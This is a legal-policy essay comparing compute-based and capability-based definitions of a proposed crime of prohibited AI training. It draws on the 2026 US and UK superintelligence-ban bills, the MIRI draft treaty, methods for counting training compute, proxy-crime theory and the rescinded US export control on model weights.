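# Defining a Crime of Prohibited AI Training: by Compute Used or by Capabilities Produced

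## The two kinds of definition and who has proposed them

A crime of prohibited AI training is the offense of building an artificial intelligence system of a kind the law forbids. The idea reached legislatures in September 2026, when members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence, a loose term for AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental work. Neither bill has become law. Almost all AI training is ordinary and harmless, so both bills need a definition that separates it from the training they would punish with prison.

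A statute can define the crime by the computation used in training or by the capabilities of the resulting model. A compute-defined offense punishes anyone who uses more than a stated amount of computation to train a model without permission. This is possible because training a modern AI model takes an enormous amount of computation, which engineers can count. A capability-defined offense punishes anyone who produces, holds or runs a model that can do specified things, such as break into computer networks unaided or design a biological weapon.

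The case for the capability definition is that people fear what a model can do, not the number of operations used to train it. But a developer can calculate the size of a training run before renting any chips, whereas it learns what a model can do largely by building and testing it. The capability definition therefore gives the developer less warning, which matters a good deal when the sentence may be twenty years or life. Road law has a similar pair of offences. Drivers can check their speed against the limit, but it is harder for them to be sure whether they are committing "dangerous driving", which is closer to what people object to.

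### Counting the computation

The systems at issue are large neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers train a network by adjusting these numbers, and they do it in stages. In pretraining, the network processes a huge body of text split into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the next token slightly better. Developers then fine-tune the pretrained model, which means training it further on new data or rewards. They may show it examples of good answers, or set it tasks and reinforce whatever led to success.

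Engineers measure all this in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that AI chips use, and the training compute of a model is the total number of such operations that went into training it. A standard rule of thumb gives the total for pretraining:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The software then works backward through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The rule ignores some smaller computations, notably comparing tokens with one another in long texts, but it is good enough for planning.

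Many current models send each token through only part of the network, so a model with a trillion parameters may use only a fraction of them at any step. For these models, the formula includes only the active parameters, those used for a given token.

Take a developer that plans a model with 400 billion active parameters and means to train it on 20 trillion tokens. The sum is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

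This planned model is the test case for every definition that follows. An inspector who distrusts the developer's figures can calculate the compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. Suppose the developer has 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they achieve 40 percent of that. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and the run takes six million seconds, a little under ten weeks.

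Later training adds to the total compute, by an amount that depends on the kind of training. Fine-tuning the planned model on another 100 billion tokens of written examples would add 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or half of one percent. Reinforcement learning uses more compute per token because the model must first generate its attempts (about two operations per parameter per token) before the software can train on them (six more). A trillion tokens of reinforcement learning would add 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or nearly 7 percent, and a developer could do several times as much. A compute-defined offense therefore has to state which stages of training it counts.

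### The parts of a crime

Criminal lawyers divide an offense into elements, each of which the prosecution must prove. The conduct is what the accused did. A circumstance is a fact that must hold at the time. A result is something the conduct must bring about. The mental element, or "mens rea", is what the accused must have intended, known or disregarded. In handling stolen goods, for example, the conduct is receiving the goods, the circumstance is that they were stolen, and the mental element is knowing or believing that they were. Lawyers call this a conduct crime because it requires no result. Murder is a result crime because it requires a death. In a result crime, the prosecution must also prove that the conduct caused the result.

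A compute-defined offense is a conduct crime. The conduct is running the training, and the circumstances are that the total compute exceeds the limit and the developer has no permit. If the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer using the 20,000 chips just described passes it on the fifteenth day. The offense is complete that day if the developer also has the state of mind the statute requires, regardless of what the finished model can do.

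An offense of producing a model with a forbidden ability is a result crime. The same ten weeks of training break no law until the model has the ability, and no meter on the machines shows when that happens. The prosecutor has to prove that the model has the ability and that this developer's training produced it. If the ability never appears, there is no completed offense. There might be an attempt, but an attempt generally requires intent to produce the result, and a developer that merely wanted a better model may not have had that intent.

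Capability can also be a circumstance of the offense rather than a result, as when the offense is keeping or operating a dangerous model. The model's ability is then a circumstance in the same way as the theft in the case of the stolen goods. A drafter can also make capability part of the mental element. The clearest example is ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind the UK proposal. (ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.) Under clause 7, a person commits an offense by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop a superintelligent system, or by engaging in activities with reckless disregard for the risk of developing one. A person can commit this offense even if no such system ever exists. Clause 9 does require an existing system, because it punishes deploying or operating one.

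Clause 7 applies before a superintelligence is built because its drafters expect a finished one to be beyond the reach of any court, and prosecution by then to be too late. But the case would then depend on the risk and on how the developer dealt with it. Recklessness usually means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and ControlAI's draft has a wider test. Under either test, a jury would have to decide how likely a training run was to produce something that nobody has yet produced.

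### Three proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 in a press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill uses both kinds of definition. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses people across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also impose a pause on "advanced" systems, those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and safety rules in place. The planned model would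 use nearly five times that many operations, so its developer could not begin training it during the pause.

Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a maximum of 20 years in prison for anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent "the pauses and prohibitions", and compares this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. The bill as introduced seems narrower. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that certain company decision-makers, and individuals outside any company, could face the 20 years if they recklessly violate the law. The Standard adds that others could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

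Both versions went to committee, and the Associated Press report in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of a Congress, but Sanders has said he intends to revive this one when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

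Most of the criticism in the United States has been about the ban itself rather than how the bill defines it. Opponents of sweeping restrictions argue that China would continue developing AI while American developers stopped, which Global News lists among the central objections. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the subject seriously but asked for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). TechRadar came closer to addressing the definition, pointing out that computers have long beaten people at particular tasks, so regulators would have to decide when improvement across a broad enough range of abilities becomes unacceptable.

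In Britain, ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's central definition is based on capability. A system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security by overcoming or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Under ControlAI's published draft, which may differ in detail from the presented bill, an individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to order the model forfeited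 and, in most cases, destroyed. The draft mentions compute only as a resource for the government to monitor through suppliers, so exceeding a certain number of operations is not in itself a crime.

That fits the drafters' stated aim. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI writes that a companion draft, which the group has shown to congressional offices, would prohibit superintelligence while other AI development continues. Miotti contrasts this with AI companies' talk of "pacing" the whole field. A compute limit cannot easily separate superintelligence from other AI, because it applies to every large model, dangerous or not.

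The UK government declined to back the bill on the day Sobel presented it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers did not think it the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Three days later, according to Stan, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to ask for his support. The Commons had scheduled the second reading, normally a bill's first full debate, for 13 November. Bills of this type rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged this one unlikely to get much further without government backing. The second reading debate does not seem to have taken place, because Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a backbench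 debate set for 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

The remaining proposal is older and relies on compute. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards superintelligence built with present methods as a likely cause of human extinction, published a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fiftieth of what the planned model needs, and supervise smaller runs within a set range. States that broke the agreement would face sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of a forbidden project. A developer would go to prison only under a domestic law that put the agreement into effect. No government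 backed the proposal when it appeared, and the researchers wrote that the political will did not yet exist. The two bills of 2026 share its aim, since each would commit its government to seeking an international ban.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI chose to count operations for two practical reasons. First, nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, so they set a low limit as a precaution. Second, frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which rival governments can find and monitor, whereas neither government would trust the other's claims about what a secret model can do. The researchers do not consider the limit sufficient, because better algorithms and data make a model trained at any given scale more capable each year. Their agreement would therefore also prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence, including research that uses hardly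 any computation.

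## Crimes defined by the amount of training compute

To apply a law against training with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a court would need to know which operations to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, points out that the field has no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run and leave out test runs and everything the developer does to the model afterwards.

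Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pretraining compute. They argue that the link between compute and performance was established on pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the compute, and that remeasuring every fine-tuned version would burden the many companies that adapt other people's models. The second argument has since weakened. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20 percent of the compute for its reasoning model R1 after pretraining. A criminal law that ignored later training would also encourage evasion, because a developer could stop pretraining just below the limit and label the rest of the training as something else.

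Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly changes the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The second condition matters for programs like AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while training the network on that move took only about 10¹¹. A law that counted only parameter changes would miss more than 99 percent of the computation. The proposal excludes abandoned experiments, and it also excludes text written by another model, since any developer could reuse that text. By contrast, a recital in the EU's AI Act lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities that count.

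A statute also needs a rule for counting operations in different number formats. AI chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a developer might claim that an 8-bit operation should count as half. The MIRI draft treaty rules out this discount by counting either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The statute should also say "operations", as Heim and Koessler do, rather than "floating-point operations", because future training may use whole numbers.

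Given those choices, the offense might read as follows. A person is guilty if, without a permit, they carry out or commission computation that changes a model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model, once the model's total computation since its first training step exceeds the limit. The total has to be counted per model rather than per run, or a developer could avoid the limit by splitting the training into several runs. This offense is complete only when the total passes the limit, so a legislature that wants the police to be able to act sooner could also make it an offense to start a run that the developer plans to take past the limit, which would be complete on the first day of the run.

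### The limits in the MIRI draft

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without asking permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report the run in advance and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and they may allow only training methods from an approved list. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans training, although the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of an existing model.

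The planned model's 20,000 chips would use up the compute allowed without supervision in about 21 minutes and reach the prohibited range after 35 hours. To stay legal with 400 billion active parameters, the developer would have to stop training after about 417 billion tokens instead of 20 trillion. Alternatively, the developer could shrink the model to 20 billion parameters and train it on 8.3 trillion tokens.

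If the developer had finished the model before the treaty took effect, it could keep the model. But the fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens in the earlier example would use more than twice the compute allowed for later training, so the developer would have to stop at about 42 billion tokens. This limit is lower because developers have already published the parameters of many large models. No government can take those parameters back, but governments could still prevent anyone from improving the models a great deal.

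The draft's definitions do not specify whether the compute limit applies to each training run on a model or to the total across runs. Ten rounds of fine-tuning at 0.9 × 10²³ FLOP would each stay within the limit but together use nine times that limit. Under the treaty, inspectors could refuse the later rounds. A prosecutor relying only on the numerical limit would have no case, so a domestic criminal law would need a rule that counts the total compute across runs on the same model.

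### Whether compute tracks danger

Scher and colleagues would rather have limited training by what the resulting system can do. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. The argument for compute as a substitute has four premises:

1. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models more dangerous.
2. A developer can calculate its total before it starts.
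3. Outsiders can check the total.
4. The harmless training that the limit also forbids is a price worth paying.

Heim and Koessler favor compute thresholds but call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". They trace the connection between the two in steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting data. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. The relationship between compute and loss is the best established, and developers rely on it when they plan. Capability increases less regularly. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its early models could hardly add or multiply, and the ability seemed to arrive suddenly at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Risk depends on more than the model, including who wants to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack.

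Later training further weakens the link between compute and capability. Erben and colleagues describe a small model (1.3 billion parameters) whose score on a standard test of mathematical reasoning rose from 45 to 68 percent after fine-tuning that used about 2 percent of its original compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pretraining can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. Adding the later operations to the total, as a careful statute would, hardly helps because they can greatly improve a model while barely raising the total.

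Allowing a dangerous model below the compute limit is worse than prohibiting a harmless one above it, because preventing dangerous models is the purpose of the ban. This is the argument for a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP. A limit that low also prohibits more harmless training runs, so the argument depends heavily on society losing little by giving them up.

### What a developer knows before training

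Compute is much easier to predict before training than capabilities are, and the EU already relies on this. Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of it becoming known that it will. Passing the threshold leads to safety duties, not prosecution. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that the two weeks run from when the developer reaches the threshold or can reasonably foresee reaching it. The Commission's guidelines justify this on the grounds that training a large model "takes considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", as quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission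 will base its enforcement on them.

Erben and colleagues worked out when a developer can know how much compute a training run will use. Three to twelve months before training, when the developer is planning its computing infrastructure, the estimate is very uncertain. It is still substantially uncertain one to three months before, when engineers are designing the model. Small-scale experiments two to six weeks before training reduce the uncertainty. The developer has high confidence once it commits the chips and fixes the configuration, between a few days and two weeks before training starts. They recommend notification at this point because the developer has not yet used most of the compute. They warn that the dates are approximate because companies keep their schedules private.

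How early a developer knows that a training run will be prohibited also depends on how far its plan is from the limit. The planned model is 48 times over the MIRI limit, so its developer would know many months ahead, even if its first estimate were ten times too high. A developer that plans to use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP under a limit of 10²⁵ would commit the offense if it decided halfway through to use 15 percent more data, but it can keep a running count of its compute and stop before it reaches the limit. A large developer is unlikely to cross the limit by accident unless it has been careless about its own records.

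A compute limit is awkward to apply in two cases. First, some developers may move to continuous training, updating a model indefinitely without ever committing to a compute total. Erben and colleagues would then ask when the developer commits to a program that it expects to pass the limit within a set time. Second, a developer may build on someone else's model without knowing how much compute went into it. A statute could require the original developer to publish the total, or excuse people who reasonably relied on a published figure.

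### Checking from outside

People who honestly calculate the compute used in the same training run can get different results. Erben and colleagues found that estimates based on the chips and estimates based on the model's size differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. In earlier work they cite, the largest difference was about a factor of 2. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product.

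Taking the geometric mean of two estimates is sensible for a regulator deciding which models to look at, but I would not want it used in a criminal trial. Suppose one method gives 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the other gives 1.26 × 10²⁵. The geometric mean is about 1.06 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit even though one accepted method puts the developer under it. A jury could hardly be sure of guilt. The statute should either name one method or require the prosecution to show that both estimates exceed the limit. The planned model avoids this problem under a limit of 10²⁵, because even half its estimated compute is more than twice the limit.

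Lying is harder to deal with than rounding. Comparing a developer's figures with one another will expose inconsistencies, but Erben and colleagues concede that it cannot reliably detect fraud. Cloud companies' billing and usage records would be better evidence, but a developer could get around them by splitting the work among several companies, or might own the data center itself.

Some developers may not declare their training runs. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with more than 100,000 top-end chips are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The planned model's 20,000 chips would probably attract attention, but a run that barely exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP in the same ten weeks would need only about 420 of them. Lowering the limit for safety therefore makes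 the crime easier to hide, which is why the MIRI draft would move every cluster larger than 16 top-end chips into a monitored facility. A country that adopted the limit without the monitoring would mostly catch developers who reported their totals honestly.

### The harmless runs

By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. The proposed limit would forbid repeating either training run, even though both models are already in wide circulation and anyone can download them.

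The limit would also apply to organizations much smaller than the giant companies. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $7 million to rent, excluding staff and experiments. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $700,000, which a small company or a well-funded university laboratory could afford. Erben and colleagues thought even 10²⁵ was too low for the EU's purposes, since it would cover older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and recommended 10²⁶ instead. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. A legislator who chose that threshold in 2025 therefore could not have known whether the law would affect a few projects or a whole industry.

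Heim and Koessler propose using compute as a filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then testing those models to determine what their developers must do. They write that criminal law "should of course not hinge on compute thresholds", but in context they mean liability after some harm has happened, so the remark does not quite apply to a ban on training. Their broader principle does apply. They hold that cruder measures should have milder and more provisional consequences, which weighs against prison sentences for crossing a compute threshold.

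Scher and colleagues accept the crude measure because they think that if there is even a 10 percent chance that continued development ends in human extinction, losing some useful models is a minor loss by comparison. Anyone who accepts that estimate should probably accept the fourth premise too, but people who think the danger is unlikely or many years away will see a law that stops a great deal of useful work for little benefit. This disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, so better measurement of compute would not settle it.

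### How a fixed number ages

Suppose a legislature has chosen the right number for this year. Better algorithms will soon make it too high. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years the requirement is

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ rᵗ

Scher and colleagues use a figure of 3 for r, from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, which comes to about 2.5 times a year. Both are averages over past models. Erben and colleagues caution that testing efficiency at the largest scales is prohibitively expensive, so nobody has good measurements where a ban would matter most. It is therefore worth also trying a rate twice as fast as the MIRI figure. For a capability that takes 10²⁶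 FLOP today, the results are:

| Years from now | Falling 3 times a year | Falling 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

With a legal limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could lawfully train this model after about two years and one month at the slower rate, or after fifteen months at the faster one. With the MIRI limit of 10²⁴, the developer would have to wait a little over four years at the slower rate, or about two and a half at the faster one. A bill can easily spend a year or two in a legislature, so much of the safety margin could be gone by the time the crime came into force.

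Progress is also uneven from year to year. Ho and others credit the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with cutting the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Another such advance could make a cautious limit lax before any legislature could respond.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues want the EU's threshold to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models. The compute used for the largest models has been growing four- or fivefold a year, so their threshold would have to rise to keep the list short. A criminal ban is meant to prevent a particular danger, so its threshold has to fall as producing that danger takes less compute, though it could rise again if society learned to defend itself. A government that copied a regulator's threshold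 into its criminal code would be using a number designed to rise when the criminal limit needs to fall.

Lowering the limit eventually stops working. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform about 5 × 10²³ operations in a year, and their draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would come within reach of such a cluster in just under five years at the slower rate, or about three at the faster one. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible. Their ban on research is meant to prevent this, but it depends on what the research is about and lacks the precision that made compute attractive.

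### Punishing a stand-in

A compute-defined offense forbids using a large amount of computation, which is harmless in itself, because some of the people doing so might produce something dangerous. Criminal-law theorists call this kind of offense a proxy crime. *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2022) uses the term for conduct that the law punishes only as a means of targeting other, harmful conduct. For example, American banking law makes it a crime to split up cash deposits so that the bank will not have to report them, even if the depositor earned the money honestly, because the reports help investigators find people who did not.

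*Proxy Crimes and Overcriminalization* (2022) collects the best-known statements on proxy crimes. Douglas Husak defines them as offenses whose purpose is something other than preventing the conduct they forbid. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan write, "We reject proxy crimes." The objection comes most naturally to retributivists, who believe that the state may punish people only because they deserve it. If the developer trained the planned model in secret and it turned out to be a good translator with no dangerous abilities, a retributivist would ask what the developer had done to deserve prison. The possibility that other people's large models might have been dangerous does not seem to answer that question.

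Bystranowski (2017), in *Retributivism, Consequentialism, and the Risk of Punishing the Innocent*, argues that retributivists have strong reason to insist on a high standard of proof in criminal trials, whereas people who judge punishment by its effects may sometimes want to relax it. A proxy crime can relax the standard in effect without changing it officially, because the prosecutor still has to prove the number of operations beyond reasonable doubt but never has to prove that anyone was in danger. The MIRI draft goes further by providing that unauthorized development above its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This may be a reasonable working rule between suspicious governments, but a criminal court applying it would wrongly convict the maker of the translator of trying to build a superintelligence. A domestic law should call the offense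 training without permission.

The usual reply is that doing something risky without permission is wrong even if no harm results. A pilot who flies passengers without a license wrongs them even if the plane lands safely, because they were entitled to have someone check the pilot's competence. Similarly, a developer that ignores a permit system decides on everyone's behalf that its model will be safe, when nobody can yet be sure. It also gains an advantage over competitors that stopped to apply for a permit. On this view, the developer of the translator did something wrong even though its model turned out to be harmless.

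I find this reply persuasive where developers can apply for a permit. If a competent agency would have approved the translator within a reasonable time, the developer had a fair way to comply and chose not to use it. The reply is weaker under a flat ban, because a developer that could never have obtained permission has not bypassed any check. Supporters of a ban then have to argue that every run above the limit is itself an unacceptable gamble. That is hard to maintain for runs of 10²⁴ FLOP using 2025 methods, because people already use many models trained with that much compute. It is more plausible for future methods, which could make a run of the same size far more dangerous.

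The length of the prison sentence is a separate problem. Skipping a permit might justify a fine, an order to delete the model, or, if the act was deliberate, a short prison term. Twenty years is a punishment for endangering many people, and the number of operations used in training does not prove that the defendant did that.

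## Export controls that classify model weights by training compute

The United States came close to making a twenty-year sentence depend on the number of operations used to train an AI model. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule dealt with AI chips, but it also added entry 4E091, which covers the weights of very large unpublished models, to the list of controlled technology. The law firm briefing *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, from Steptoe, describes this as the first export control on model weights.

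The rule did not limit training. A developer in Texas could train a model with 10²⁷ operations without permission, as long as the weights stayed in the country. The developer needed a license to send them abroad, and anyone who already had them abroad needed one to transfer them. The regulated conduct was therefore exporting or transferring the weights, and training compute was a circumstance, like the theft in the example of stolen goods.

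### What 4E091 covered

The entry covered the parameters of any unpublished model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, about twice what the planned model would use. Fine-tuning counted toward the total, but collecting and curating the training data did not.

The Bureau of Industry and Security called compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures if any appeared. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because people around the world already had copies of models trained with less compute, so controlling those would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation of models, which would exceed the threshold, to make it much easier to do things that threaten national security.

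Companies based in the United States or in 18 listed places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could generally receive the weights without a license, subject to security conditions. The agency would normally refuse a license to send them to a company based anywhere else. Foreign customers could still use the model over the internet, because the agency was worried about the weights themselves. Someone who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards more easily, and nobody can recall the copies.

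The rule also applied to models trained abroad on chips subject to American export controls. Such a model remained subject to the rule even after further training on other chips. The holder of a foreign model therefore had to know how much compute and what kind of chips had been used to train it.

Published weights were exempt, regardless of training compute. A developer would have needed a license to send a controlled model to one customer in Brazil, but not to put the same file on a public website. The agency accepted this for the time being because it knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it thought the benefits of open models to small companies and safety researchers outweighed the risks.

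A second exclusion made the line move. An unpublished model was controlled only if it met both of these conditions:

training compute ≥ 10²⁶

training compute ≥ M

M is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. In January 2025 only the first condition mattered. If someone later published a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to match, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10²⁶, and developers could export any unpublished model below it without a license under 4E091.

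People who fine-tuned a published model and kept the result private could add up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25 percent of M if that was higher, before the result could become subject to export controls. With M at 2 × 10²⁶, they could add up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The threshold could rise but never fall below 10²⁶ operations. That would be a serious defect in a ban on dangerous training, because the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. It makes more sense for an export control, which is meant to keep rivals from getting what they don't already have, since they have little reason to steal a model weaker than one they can download.

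Still, this is a strange way to define a crime, because a Chinese company could have narrowed an American offense by publishing a good enough model. An exporter also could not always classify its own model by adding up operations, because M depended on how capable someone else's model was. The exporter could classify the model itself, using government guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask the agency to decide.

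### Penalties, and the decision to rescind

The penalties came from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which also covers many other goods and technologies. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* (2019) section makes it unlawful to violate an export regulation, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to cause a violation. Under the same section, anyone who willfully commits such an act, or aids and abets it, faces a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual faces up to 20 years in prison. In export cases, "willfully" generally means that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful. Civil penalties do not require willfulness. They can reach $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties*.

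The government abandoned 4E091 on 13 May 2025, two days before compliance was required, so no court had to decide how a prosecutor would prove a model's training compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American industry. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), and the department said that a formal notice and a replacement would follow. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that the department did not say when the replacement would come or what it would contain.

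AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, lists the AI Diffusion Rule as defunct (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). As of late 2026, it is unclear whether any later rule or bill has revived controls on weights. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved to case-by-case license reviews for certain commercially available products, but that change seems to concern chips. Older export rules also require licenses for particular recipients and uses, such as weapons programs, regardless of how much compute a model took to train.

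The idea could easily return in another form. If a pause like the one in Sanders and Casar's bill covered sharing or keeping an "advanced" system as well as training one, a person could commit the crime without training anything.

### Compute as part of a model's past

A developer can check its own records to see whether it exceeded a training limit, but someone who receives a copy of the weights may have no records. The recipient can determine the number of parameters from the file, but calculating training compute also requires the number of training tokens, which the file does not record. A model with 400 billion active parameters reaches 10²⁶ operations at about 42 trillion tokens. The same model trained on 20 trillion tokens would use less than half as much compute, but its file would be the same size.

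The recipient could test the model and estimate its training compute from the scores, but only poorly, because better data or methods can produce the same scores with less compute. Some countries allow trade in antique ivory but not recent ivory, a rule that is easier to enforce because a laboratory can often determine a tusk's age. There is no comparably simple test for a model's training compute.

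How much a person can know about a model's training compute depends on their part in its history. The original developer knows the total, while a cloud company knows only how much it supplied. The AI Diffusion Rule relied on the cloud company's knowledge. It warned cloud companies that they might be aiding a violation if they helped train a controlled model for a customer based outside the places listed in the rule. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the weights, then either apply for a license or tell the customer to apply.

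Someone who fine-tunes an unpublished model knows only the last part of the sum. Suppose a company licenses a model and trains it for another 10²⁴ operations. If the original training took 9.95 × 10²⁵, the company has just created a controlled model. If it took 9 × 10²⁵, the company has not. Its own work was the same in both cases. (Whether it should also answer for what the modified model can do is a question about responsibility for later changes.)

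Some of the compute behind a model can also go uncounted for reasons that have little to do with safety. In distillation, a developer uses a large model to write training examples for a small one, which gains some of the large model's ability. But the small model is a new set of weights with its own compute total, and 4E091 did not count the collection of training data toward that total. A developer could probably have exported a distilled model trained with 10²⁵ operations freely, even if 4E091 restricted the export of the large model.

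### Missing and false records

If nobody kept records, prosecutors would have to reconstruct the training from cloud bills, electricity use and engineers' testimony. They might succeed against the original developer. Convicting someone who exported a copy that had passed through three companies would be much harder, because prosecutors would have to prove both the total compute and that the accused knew the export was unlawful.

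When training records are missing, a legislature could presume that a large model exceeds the compute limit unless its holder proves otherwise. That seems fair to a developer that destroyed its own logs, but it is unfair to a later holder, who never had them and cannot recreate them without repeating the training.

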